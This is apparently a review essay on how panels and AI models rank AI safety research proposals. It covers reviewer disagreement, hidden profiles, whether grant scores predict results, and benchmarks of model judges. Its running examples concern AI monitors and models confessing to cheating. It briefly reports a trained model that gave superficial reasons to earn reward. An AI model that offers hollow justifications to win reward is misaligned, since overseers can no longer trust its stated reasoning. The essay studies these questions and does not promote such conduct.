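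Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. One arose because raters interpreted a text differently. In another, raters differed over how convincing they found an argument about freedom that compares a person born without legs to one whose legs the government removed at birth. In the third, the position was that the state should move households to mix ethnic groups, and the critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters disagreed about whether this was a new point or something that anyone who proposes forced moves must already have considered. Their overall scores for the critique ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

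Proposal reviewers have the same difficulty with familiar objections. Everyone who experiments on small models knows large ones may behave differently. Some reviewers will mark the confession proposal down for this, while others will assume the researchers have already allowed for it. An organiser can prevent some of these disputes by telling reviewers beforehand to count a familiar objection only if it is worse for the proposal under review than for most.

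### Assigned critics and unshared facts

When all the members of a panel like the same proposal, they might not look for objections. Organisers can assign members to find some. In devil's advocacy, one member attacks the plan the group favours. In dialectical inquiry, some members build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the group debates both plans.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, report that earlier research had found that groups using either method made better strategic decisions than groups that only sought consensus. In their own data, groups using either method made better recommendations than their average member had made alone. This standard is easy to meet, since a group could meet it by adopting its second-best member's plan.

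Comparisons of the two methods slightly favour devil's advocacy. In the laboratory experiment in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, groups with a devil's advocate considered more options and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* that devil's advocacy led to better assumptions but took longer, though they studied only 25 groups. All these groups worked on planning or business problems, so the results may not carry over to research proposals.

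Real disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately favoured the same option, and in others one member had favoured a different one. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. A member who really disagreed did more than a devil's advocate to stop the group from looking mainly for information that supported its favourite. One likely reason is that colleagues can dismiss an assigned critic as playing a part.

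Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey studied groups that had to decide repeatedly whether to keep putting money into a losing option. Groups were less inclined to persist when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. An organiser who has collected private rankings can use them to form groups whose members disagree, and assign a devil's advocate only where no such group is possible.

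Argument can also bring out facts that only one reviewer knows. Suppose three reviewers all know the same two points in favor of the monitor proposal, and each knows a different point in favor of the confession proposal. The first knows that a suitable set of training examples already exists, the second that a developer has promised to use the results, and the third that a small trial went well. If all these points matter equally, each reviewer sees two points for the monitor proposal and one for the confession proposal, so all three prefer the monitor proposal. But together they know three points for the confession proposal and only two for the monitor proposal. No way of combining their scores can show that the confession proposal is better, because every reviewer scored the monitor proposal higher.

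Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and discussion doesn't always reveal it. If each of the three reviewers has a 50% chance of mentioning any point they know, a point that all three know comes up 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), but a point that only one knows comes up 50% of the time. On average, the panel hears 1.75 of the two shared points for the monitor proposal and 1.5 of the three unshared points for the confession proposal, so it may still choose wrongly.

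Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates in a problem of this kind, and concluded that groups chose better when their members started out with different preferences. Klocke (2007) cites the experiment to support the more general rule that groups make better decisions when they process more relevant information. In *TASTE*, about 12 of the 129 disagreements arose because one reviewer knew of earlier work and the other didn't. Reviewers who agree have less reason to mention such facts, so an organiser should ask everyone to write down anything relevant that the others may not know.

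### Does criticism make panels cautious?

Critical opinions may influence reviewers more than favourable ones do. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two real grant competitions at an American medical school, where 369 reviewers judged 97 proposals. Each reviewer scored a proposal online on a scale that ran up to 8 or 9. The researchers then showed most of them a range of invented scores, attributed to other reviewers, and let them revise their own. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores lowered theirs by 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45.

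Part of this gap may come from reviewers' initial scores, since somebody who gives a 9 can't see a higher score and somebody who gives a 1 can't see a lower one. When Lane and colleagues kept only reviews with initial scores near the middle, where reviewers could have seen either, the average change was −0.63 after seeing lower scores and +0.56 after seeing higher ones. The gap widened again, with changes of −0.91 and +0.51, when they compared each reviewer's reactions across several proposals. Criticism probably does influence reviewers more than praise, but how much more is uncertain.

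Reviewers in this experiment saw only invented scores, with no arguments attached, but still came up with arguments after seeing them. One reviewer gave a proposal a 5, saw scores of 1–3, and lowered the 5 to a 3, then explained that the applicants had not said how they would rule out another influence on their results. The weakness may have been real, and the low scores may have led the reviewer to look again and find it. But reviewers can also make up reasons for a change they made just to fit in.

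Lane and colleagues suggest that sharing opinions favours conservative projects, by which they mean those with few weaknesses rather than those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses. If half of a proposal's reviewers lower their scores by 0.76 points and the other half raise theirs by 0.45, its average falls by about 0.16, whereas the average of a proposal on which everyone agrees stays the same. Sharing scores would then slightly penalise proposals that divide reviewers, as novel ones may. If the changes are measured on middle scores, however, the penalty is only about 0.03 points.

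The effect on who wins could still be large when proposals are close. In 160 reviews, the invented scores happened to match other reviewers' real scores. Reviewers lowered their own scores in 40 of these reviews and raised them in 14, and in both competitions two-fifths of the original winners would have lost their awards. Lane and colleagues did not measure how risky the projects were or how they turned out, so the study does not show whether the new winners were more cautious choices.

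Panels can also be cautious when reviewers don't discuss the proposals. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that funders usually average reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get high scores from everyone. An organiser who cancelled the discussion to protect unusual proposals would still have this problem.

Defenders of criticism can reply that a panel is supposed to find fatal flaws. However cheap and novel the confession proposal is, it is worth little if its experiment can't distinguish an honest report from an imitation. If one reviewer notices such a flaw and four do not, the panel should move towards that reviewer's view. The sociologist Robert Merton called the habit of scrutinising every claim "organized skepticism" and thought it helped make science successful.

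This reply is convincing when the flaw is in something the whole project depends on, but many objections are not of that kind. Lane and colleagues note that reviewers of a finished paper can see its strengths and mainly look for weaknesses, while reviewers of a plan have to forecast both. Authors can also still fix a plan. A missing control group may ruin a finished study, but adding one to a plan may take only a sentence and a little more money. Panels should therefore ask whether the authors could fix a flaw before letting it decide the ranking.

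### A written record for one pair

An organiser can keep criticism in proportion by asking for the best case on each side. Here is an invented record for the confession and monitor proposals:

| | Confession proposal | Monitor proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest point in favour | Two people can finish it in four months, and developers can act on either result. | Many safety plans rely on one AI system checking another, and a theorem could cover systems that nobody has built yet. |
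| Strongest objection | The model may confess only because the test question resembles its training examples. | The proof may need assumptions about shared errors that do not hold for real models. |
| Reply | The team can ask about cheating in unfamiliar ways, and can include tasks that the model solved honestly. | The team can first measure how often existing pairs of models miss the same things. |
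| Doubt that remains | Large models may behave differently. | Future models may not fit the measurements. |

Two of the three reviewers put the confession proposal first. They would reverse their ranking if a two-week pilot found that the confessions disappeared when the team reworded the question, or if measurements on existing models showed that the proof's main assumption roughly holds. The third reviewer accepts everything in the table but gives more weight to importance, so she prefers the monitor proposal. She would change her mind only if the measurements showed that the assumption was badly wrong.

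The scores alone would show the funder only that the panel had split two to one. The record of the arguments also shows that a short pilot might settle the matter for two reviewers, and that the third disagrees about priorities, which the funder can set.

The panel could also rate the objections as Cooper and colleagues do. Suppose that, after the replies, the objection to the confession proposal removes 20% of its value, leaving 80%, and the objection to the monitor proposal removes 45%, leaving 55%. The monitor proposal is still better if it was originally worth more than about 1.45 times as much as the confession proposal (0.80/0.55). Reviewers can therefore agree on both objections and still disagree on the ranking, because the ranking also depends on what they think each project would be worth if it worked.

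Keeping records takes time, but the organiser can limit them to proposals near the cutoff. Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. At ten minutes each, four reviewers could rate the main objection to each of six proposals in four hours of combined work. Rating the main objection to all 74 proposals in the fellowship round would take them about 49 hours, and the reviewers would also have to write the objections and replies.

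A record that lists one objection on each side may make a fatal flaw and a minor complaint look equally serious, so reviewers should be free to write that they found no serious objection. A good writer can also make a weak point look strong. But when the project is finished, the funder can check which objections were right, while a score of 3 could show only that the panel had rated the proposal too high or too low.

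## Do the proposals ranked higher turn out better?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) found that five experts voting by majority picked the better of two AI research ideas in 22 of 45 cases, about as often as chance. Grant panels in medical research seem to do a little better, because applications with better scores lead to more cited work on average. We found no comparable check on AI safety proposals.

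### Picking the winning idea

Wen and colleagues took the ideas from published conference papers. Each pair was two methods for the same task, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. They counted an idea as better if it scored higher on more of the paper's benchmarks, so the experts' question had a right answer.

The 25 experts worked in groups of five, with one group for each of five topics, including alignment. About two-thirds of them had published on their topic. They spent an average of nine minutes on each judgement and did not discuss the ideas with one another.

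| Who chose | Pairs right, out of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained model | 29 | 64.4% |

With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the expert majority's accuracy runs from about 35% to 63%, and the interval for the model's runs from about 50% to 77%. The model got seven more pairs right than the majority did. If it was right on 15 pairs that the majority got wrong, and wrong on 8 that the majority got right, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

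The 60.0% is weak evidence about whether some experts had real skill, because Wen and colleagues chose the best expert on each topic after seeing the results. Each topic had nine pairs on average. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the luckiest will get about 69% right on average.

Wen and colleagues also report that experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which they compare to agreement between conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote helps to make the majority. Five coin tosses split 5–0 in 2 of 32 cases, 4–1 in 10 and 3–2 in 20, so the average toss matches the majority

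(2 × 100% + 10 × 80% + 20 × 60%) / 32 ≈ 68.8%

of the time. The experts were only about six points above this. Depending on how many votes were unanimous, their 75.1% means that two experts agreed with each other on roughly 55% to 63% of pairs, much like grant reviewers.

These figures show that an organiser can badly overestimate accuracy by inferring it from agreement. If the experts had made their mistakes independently, an agreement rate of 55% would mean that each was right about 66% of the time, and by the jury theorem a majority of five would be right about 78% of the time. Even the top of the interval for the majority's accuracy is well below 78%, so the experts probably shared some misleading impressions. For example, Wen and colleagues found that people often preferred the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one.

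The experts might have done better on other pairs, since Wen and colleagues call these 45 a challenging subset. Their model was right 77% of the time on the full set of 1,585, more often than on the 45. They had trained the model, a version of GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs and given it a tool for finding related papers. It also picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs built from unpublished work. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Each of those pairs compared a new idea with an existing method, so a rule that always chose the same side could also have scored above 50%. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) have since trained smaller models on a similar task in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*.

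Winning on benchmarks is a narrow kind of success, and reviewers of safety proposals also have to judge whether a result would matter. But predicting the result is a large part of reviewing, and these experts could not do it reliably in nine minutes.

### Judging the same ideas before and after the work

Published ideas have already passed some selection that most proposals have not. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) therefore paid 43 researchers to carry out one untested idea each. The ideas were all new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by experts and 24 by a language model. Reviewers had scored them all in an earlier study.

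The researchers chose topics they knew, and each received a randomly selected idea from one of those topics without learning who or what had written it. They could change details of the experiments but not the method itself. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a four-page paper. A new group of 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, then scored the papers and the code. The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

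| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas had higher average scores than the human ideas on all four measures before the projects were carried out, but lower ones on all four afterwards. With 43 projects, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is hard to explain by chance.

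Scores given before the work was done were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would do best. The correlation between ideas' overall scores before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. A funder relying on the early scores would have ordered about 55% of pairs of human ideas, and 47% of pairs of AI ideas, the same way as the later reviewers.

These correlations are very uncertain. With 19 human ideas, the interval around 0.16 runs from about −0.32 to 0.57. Noise in the reviews also pushes the correlations towards zero. If the average scores at each stage had a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation would be no higher than 0.5, even if both groups of reviewers measured the same quality.

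The reviewers' comments help explain why the scores changed. Before the work, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed and asked how interesting that would be. Afterwards, they had the results, and they also noticed faults that hardly anyone had mentioned earlier, such as high computing costs and missing comparisons with existing methods.

Some ideas also lost their best feature when researchers carried them out. One AI idea had been praised for its plan to have native speakers rate a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead, and a reviewer then complained that nobody had checked the answers by hand. Researchers replaced human raters in six of the AI ideas, mainly to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the main finding. Still, a panel could have caught the problem beforehand by asking whether the budget covered the raters.

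Overall scores may have fallen partly because the task changed. The later reviewers judged papers by conference standards, which may be stricter than the standards people apply to ideas. But this would affect human and AI ideas alike, so it can't easily explain why scores for the AI ideas fell further.

### Do better grant scores lead to better research?

Medical funders have records of far more projects. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed data from an earlier study of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH converts panels' scores into percentiles, where 0 is best.

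The earlier study found that grants with better scores had better results. It compared grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year, and controlled for applicants' publications, experience and institutions. Grants scored about ten percentile points worse had, on average, 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The applications apparently gave the panels useful information that they could not have found in the applicants' CVs.

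Fang and colleagues kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, percentiles explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A grant with more citations than the median had a better percentile than one with fewer only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of 0, the best possible, 334 produced no citations.

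Both findings can be true, because a small average difference is compatible with a huge spread. In Fang and colleagues' data, each percentile point was worth nearly ten citations, so a grant ranked ten points higher should receive about 96 more. But the standard deviation in the earlier study was nearly 600. Suppose a funder compares two equally large groups of grants, one ranked ten points higher than the other. If citations followed a bell curve, the chances would be roughly these:

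| Grants in each group | Chance that the higher-ranked group gets more citations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 60 | 82% |
| 1,000 | over 99% |

A few grants attract a large share of citations, so citations don't follow a bell curve and the figures are only a guide. They suggest that an agency with thousands of grants gains by following its panels' scores, even though the scores help very little in choosing between two applicants for the last grant. For a safety fund that makes 60 awards, the scores are more useful than they are for that single choice, but less useful than they are for the large agency.

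Fang and colleagues go further, arguing that percentiles between 3 and 20 can't separate good applications from one another. They suggest that the NIH could identify the top fifth and choose among them at random. They note that neighbouring percentiles did not differ significantly. But each percentile contained only about 5,000 grants, and chance could easily produce a gap of ten citations between two groups of that size, so the test would often miss a difference as large as the average one between neighbouring percentiles.

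They also suggest that part of the link between scores and citations comes from changes over time. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, and the NIH became more selective, so newer grants tended to have both better percentiles and more citations. This can't explain the earlier study's main result, which came from comparing grants reviewed in the same year.

### Rejected proposals, unequal support and citations

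Both NIH studies cover only funded projects. If a panel rejected the best proposal of the year and nobody carried it out, the mistake would not appear in either study.

Funded low-scoring proposals are not typical of low-scoring proposals in general. About 1% of the grants in the earlier study had percentiles worse than 50, and within this group, grants with worse scores tended to be cited more. NIH officials had funded these applications as exceptions, perhaps because they saw merits that the panels had missed. The pattern therefore doesn't show that panels rank ordinary low-scoring proposals in the wrong order.

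In 2009, an economic stimulus law gave the NIH extra money, which it used to fund some projects that had narrowly missed being funded. *Project selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2015) compared these with projects funded from the regular budget. The regular projects produced more publications on average, and those publications had more impact. This is some evidence that the panels had chosen well. However, at least one NIH institute asked researchers who received stimulus money to fit projects planned for four or five years into two, which would reduce their output regardless of the projects' quality.

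Gowder describes a similar comparison of NIH awards to small healthcare companies, by researchers at Rutgers University and the University of Connecticut. On most measures, the 479 awards the NIH made first did as well as or only slightly better than the 19 it added with stimulus money. With just 19 added awards, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

A ranking can also help cause the success it seems to predict, because higher-ranked proposals may get more support. For example, a fellowship programme might give its top-ranked proposal to its most experienced fellows, with extra money for computing. Fang and colleagues describe a similar problem at the NIH, where grants that missed the cutoff but received money anyway often started late and with reduced budgets. Si and colleagues reduced this problem by assigning ideas to people at random and paying everyone at the same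 rate.

Even a perfect record of citations would mainly measure attention. If the confession study found that the training did not work, and three developers quietly changed their plans as a result, it could prevent more harm than a benchmark that a thousand papers cite. Reviewers also belong to the same field as the researchers who later cite a project, so a shared taste for fashionable methods could make scores predict citations even if the projects were not useful.

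### Reviewing as forecasting

The pilot by the Federation of American Scientists shows how a funder can rank projects using reviewers' forecasts of whether each project will reach its milestones. Reviewers also rated the scientific and social impact of each milestone from 1 to 10. Each extra point meant twice the impact, so a 6 was worth four times as much as a 4. The federation chose this scale because a few projects have far more impact than the rest.

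A milestone with an impact score of *s* therefore has a value of 2ˢ. If reaching the second milestone includes reaching the first, a proposal's expected value is

*P*₁*V*₁ + *P*₂(*V*₂ − *V*₁)

where *P* is the probability of reaching a milestone and *V* is the total value of the project at that point. Here are invented forecasts for the confession and monitor proposals, with one impact score instead of two:

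| | Confession proposal | Monitor proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First milestone | Measure the effect of the training in a small model | Measure how often existing models miss the same things |
| Probability | 80% | 70% |
| Impact score and value | 4, worth 16 | 3, worth 8 |
| Second milestone | Show that the training also works in a large model | Prove a theorem whose assumptions hold for real models |
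| Probability | 30% | 15% |
| Impact score and value | 6, worth 64 | 9, worth 512 |

The confession proposal has an expected value of 0.8 × 16 + 0.3 × (64 − 16) = 27.2. The monitor proposal will probably end without a theorem, but its expected value is 0.7 × 8 + 0.15 × (512 − 8) = 81.2, about three times as much. The confession proposal would offer more value per dollar if the monitor proposal cost four times as much.

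This result depends on the scale. If the funder used the impact scores directly as values, so that a 9 was worth only 1.5 times as much as a 6, the confession proposal would score higher, at 3.8 to 3.0.

Small disagreements about impact can also reverse the order. If a reviewer gave the theorem a 7 instead of a 9, the monitor proposal's expected value would drop to 23.6 and it would lose. Differences of this size are likely. When the federation asked a few life scientists to rate the scientific impact of an average NIH grant, their answers averaged 5.2 and typically differed from that average by about 1.5 points, which on this scale is almost a factor of three in impact. The federation gave its reviewers these averages so that they would use the scale similarly.

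The order is less sensitive to the theorem's probability in this example, since the monitor proposal ranks higher as long as the theorem has a better than 4% chance. But a reviewer may have little basis for saying 15% instead of 3%, because few people have made enough forecasts about unlikely theorems to know how accurate they are.

The federation averaged the values assigned to reviewers' scores rather than the scores themselves. If one reviewer gives a milestone a 4, worth 16, and another gives it an 8, worth 256, the average value is 136. The average score would be 6, which is worth only 64. Averaging values therefore favours proposals that one reviewer considers outstanding, much as the S-Process does, and is just as vulnerable to an enthusiast who overestimates.

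Most of the pilot's forecasts were consistent with each other. For three of the five proposals, reviewers gave the more ambitious milestone about half the probability of the easier one, and a higher impact. The fourth proposal's milestones were a tool for recording a worm's nerve cells, then a model of the worm's nervous system. One reviewer gave the model a lower scientific impact than the tool, apparently judging the model separately even though the team needed the tool to build it. The federation recommends stating that each later milestone includes the earlier ones.

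The result also depends on where the organiser sets the threshold. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), AI systems proposed 415 small experiments and forecast whether each would pass a threshold they had set. Four of the experiments tested the same hypothesis, and three AI reviewers thought that all four results supported it. Three of these experiments passed because their threshold was a difference of 5 percentage points, but the fourth had a threshold of 8 and failed. A project can also be useful even if it misses its target. Of the sound experiments that did not pass, the reviewers judged half informative. Funders should therefore record whether a project taught them anything, as well as whether it reached its milestones.

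A funder needs many results to find out who forecasts well. If a reviewer picks the better proposal in 62% of pairs, the funder needs the outcomes of about 130 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that the reviewer does better than chance. Few people review that many proposals in one field, and the funder would have to pay for both proposals in every pair to be carried out.

### The study that safety research needs

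The closest studies don't show whether safety proposals ranked higher turn out better. In *TASTE*, researchers ranked safety proposals, but nobody carried them out. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that *TASTE* scores judgements against experts' preferences instead of results. Si and colleagues did have 43 ideas carried out, but only six were about safety, and all six were prompting methods. Six ideas are too few to test a ranking, and these six leave out most kinds of safety research.

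A direct test would follow these steps:

1. Collect proposals from a real funding round. Remove only those that would be dangerous or impossible to carry out, so that the list includes weak proposals as well as strong ones.
2. Have two separate panels rank them. Reviewers judge privately, discuss and revise, and the organiser keeps both sets of judgements. They also forecast specific milestones.
3. Carry out every proposal, or a random sample from all parts of the list. Give each project the same time and money, and assign teams at random among those with the right skills. The teams should not know where their proposals ranked.
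4. Check the milestones, and ask new reviewers to compare the finished projects without seeing the original rankings.
5. Return after a few years to find out whether other researchers confirmed the results and whether developers used them.
6. Compare the panels' rankings with cheaper ones, such as a single reviewer's ranking or an order based on the applicants' past work.

The second step would show whether discussion improves a ranking, because the organiser could check the judgements made before and after discussion against the same results. The last step matters because a panel that beats chance may still rank proposals no better than a method that takes an afternoon.

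Testing whether higher-ranked proposals turn out better would be expensive. Suppose the true correlation between a panel's ranking and the quality of the finished work is 0.3, which means that the higher-ranked proposal turns out better in about 60% of pairs. A study would need about 85 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting this correlation. At the Anthropic Fellows Program's rate of up to $120,000 in computing per project, 85 projects could cost $10.2 million, not including pay. If the true correlation were 0.2, the study would need more than twice as many projects.

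A funder could spread an experiment over several rounds. If it makes 60 awards in each round, it could choose 54 proposals as usual and pick the other six by lottery from those it would have rejected. After one round, it could reliably detect only a very large gap between the two groups, of about 1.2 standard deviations in the quality of the finished work. After five rounds, it could detect a gap of about 0.54 standard deviations. This would test whether the panel rejects the right proposals, but not whether it ranks the accepted ones correctly.

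Small pilot experiments would cost even less. Kanke limited each experiment to 45 minutes on one graphics processor, and 412 of the 415 produced a result. This approach would suit the confession proposal, since a small team could run a miniature version in a day or two, but not the monitor proposal, which requires proving a theorem. Proving a small part of the theorem wouldn't show whether the rest could be proved. A study based on pilots would therefore be most informative about proposals that funders can already test cheaply.

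Even a full study could not settle how much a finished project matters, because that depends partly on what future AI systems are like. The organiser should therefore report how well the panels predicted results separately from how well they predicted later reviewers' opinions of the work's importance.

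## Can AI models do the comparing?

AI models can't yet replace the people who rank safety proposals. On the 92 selected pairs of proposals in *TASTE*, the best of 19 models picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Models come closer to matching individual reviewers on some other kinds of proposal, and they cost far less, so a funder might use them to add a vote or look for objections.

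### How models did on TASTE

Baig and colleagues gave each model two proposals and the same instructions as the human reviewers. The model wrote about 100 words of reasoning and estimated the probability that a particular researcher had scored the first proposal higher. They asked again with the proposals in the opposite order, and with and without the prompts that the proposals answered, then averaged the probabilities. The table shows six of the 19 models.

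| Model | Developer | Pairs matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 58% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 41% |

With 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance and the other 18 models as within the range of chance. Fable 5's result could also be luck, because it was the best of 19. If 19 models guessed independently at random, the best would match about 60% of pairs on average and the worst about 40%. The actual best and worst scores were almost exactly the same as these.

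Fable 5's improvement with extra reasoning is better evidence that it has some skill. It matched 48% of pairs at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest. When it scored one proposal at a time, it improved from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both tests. But a 12-point gain is only 11 pairs, and both tests used the same 92 labels, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

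When the models were also given examples of the researchers' earlier judgements, Kimi K3 rose to 66%, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. Baig and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models often used the examples to work out crude rules about individual reviewers. One model noted that a reviewer tended to mark down ideas that relied heavily on synthetic data. A rule like this may help a model predict that reviewer's score without judging the proposal itself.

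### Two faults in the models' judgements

Many models' answers depended on which proposal came first. A model might give the confession proposal a 70% chance of being preferred when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, a change of 25 points. Baig and colleagues measured this change for every pair, and the average ranged from 4 points for Fable 5 to 25 for Qwen3.7-Max. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency, since Qwen3.7-Max's answer changed by 16 points on average when it was asked the same question twice in the same order.

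Models whose answers changed more with the order of the proposals tended to match fewer labels (a correlation of −0.46), even though averaging over both orders should cancel a steady preference for whichever proposal comes first. Perhaps order sways a model more when it has little basis for choosing between two proposals.

Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt. Reviewers were instructed to treat all the proposals as adequate answers and judge their content. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 identify which of the models' explanations relied mainly on fit with the prompt. It flagged 42% of explanations when both proposals answered the same prompt, but only 5% when they answered different ones.

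The fault is clearest in Fable 5. When it could see the prompts, its accuracy was 69% on the 74 pairs from different prompts, close to the researchers' 76%, but only 31% on the 18 pairs from the same prompt. Hiding the prompt raised five leading models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, or about three pairs, but made no difference on average to the other 74.

Even with the prompt hidden, the five models matched only 39% to 53% of the same-prompt pairs. Hiding the prompt removed one source of error but didn't show that the models could rank similar proposals. This matters to a funder whose applicants all answer the same call. If the funder also wants fit with the call to count, it should ask for a separate score for fit.

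### Was the comparison with researchers fair?

In an online discussion of the results, a reader questioned the conclusion that models do worse than researchers, because only the researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs before giving their final scores. One author replied that a capable reasoning model should make better use of extra thinking time than of a script telling it to imitate a discussion, so varying the reasoning setting was the fairer equivalent of the researchers' discussions. But the author accepted that it might be more precise to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

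The researchers' own results support the narrower conclusion. Their agreement with held-out reviewers was 59% before discussion and 79% after, counting only pairs from different prompts on which a researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. The two figures cover different sets of pairs, and neither set exactly matches the pairs the models judged. Still, they give little reason to think that researchers working alone would have beaten Fable 5 by much.

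Some evidence also supports the author's reply. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) added weaknesses to six British grant proposals and had language models review them. A "council" of simulated reviewers, meant to imitate an expert panel, did no better than a single reading. Copies of one model have mostly the same information, so they have few facts to exchange. Different models with access to a literature search might gain more from a discussion, but the *TASTE* results don't test this.

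Baig and colleagues found a sign that the models and researchers applied different standards. They asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their importance ratings (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83) and hardly followed their novelty ratings. The researchers' labels were only weakly related to the models' importance ratings (0.07 to 0.23) but more strongly related to the models' novelty ratings (0.36 to 0.51). The models may be poor judges of importance. But if they judge it reasonably well, some of their "errors" come from giving novelty less weight than the researchers did, and a funder might prefer that weighting.

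### Training models on results

A model can learn from what happened when researchers tried an idea, instead of from reviewers' opinions. Mule and colleagues collected published methods from the leaderboards of Papers With Code, a website that tracked benchmark results. They used a language model to describe each method without its name or results, then paired methods that had competed on the same benchmark. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.8 of the standard deviation on that leaderboard, which gave them 11,488 pairs with a known winner.

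They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 10,619 of the pairs to predict the winner, given the benchmark's goal and the two descriptions. On 869 test pairs made from other ideas, it was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger model with no special training.

Mule and colleagues scored strictly for these percentages, counting a pair as correct only if the model chose the winner in both orders. Guessing at random separately for each order would score 25%, while guessing once and keeping the same answer for both would score 50%.

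The model was trained only on pairs from language processing, and it did much worse in other fields. On 705 newer pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, it scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. This is better than guessing at random each time, but no better than guessing once and sticking to the answer. However, the new test included close contests, which made it harder.

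Another version scored 67.5% on the pairs that Wen and colleagues built from conference papers. Mule and colleagues compare this with 51.4% for an untrained GPT-4.1 that could search for papers. The model that Wen and colleagues trained is a more demanding comparison. It was right on 77% of their full test set, though the two teams may have counted correct answers differently.

The most accurate model gave no reasons. Mule and colleagues also trained versions to write out their reasoning, rewarding them whenever the final answer was correct. Two of these reached about 71% accuracy, but one began to give superficial explanations. It sometimes called an idea better because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Models can earn this reward without sound reasoning, so a funder can't assume that a model's stated reasons explain its choice.

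Safety funders could use this method for research with a measurable result, such as reducing a known failure in a model. They couldn't easily use it for the monitor proposal, because there is no collection of thousands of finished theoretical projects with agreed winners.

### A tournament for funding applications

Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system for sorting applications to a university programme that funds research on social problems. The programme receives more than 70 letters of interest each year, which generalist reviewers normally cut to about 15 for subject experts to examine.

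In the AI system, several agents studied each letter by reviewing the relevant literature, looking at what else was happening in the area, and assessing the proposal from an academic's and a practitioner's point of view. A final agent read two proposals at a time with this analysis, chose the stronger and explained why. It judged more than a thousand matches, roughly 30 for each proposal. The organisers turned the results into a ranking with the Elo method from chess, in which a proposal gains points for a win, and more for beating a highly rated opponent.

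Running more comparisons can't remove a model's bias, because the same model judges every comparison. If the model favors proposals with large datasets, those proposals will keep winning.

People still reviewed every proposal and made the decisions, and applicants could opt out of the AI analysis. In the 2025–2026 round, staff ran their usual process, then showed the AI reports to the main decision-makers before the shortlist was final. The reports included points that the reviewers had missed and influenced some decisions about marginal proposals. They also helped staff choose subject experts and prepare interview questions.

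Stanford Impact Labs tested the system on more than 200 applications from four earlier years. It was about as good as the generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals the programme went on to fund, although it would have shortlisted slightly different ones. The test favoured the reviewers, since a proposal they had left off the shortlist had little chance of funding. It also measured only how well the system predicted past decisions, not whether those decisions were good. Agents that search the literature might find news of an old grant, so such tests need safeguards against that.

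The AI ranking took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual first stage. Stanford Impact Labs also found that the system might change its decisions more in some fields and for some research methods, but could not yet tell whether that was bias or better judgement.

### Replacing reviewers

The strongest result in favour of replacing reviewers with AI models comes from student proposals. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 one-page proposals from 35 teams, covering 20 questions about machine learning and language processing. It compared each model's rankings with the average ranking of a human panel.

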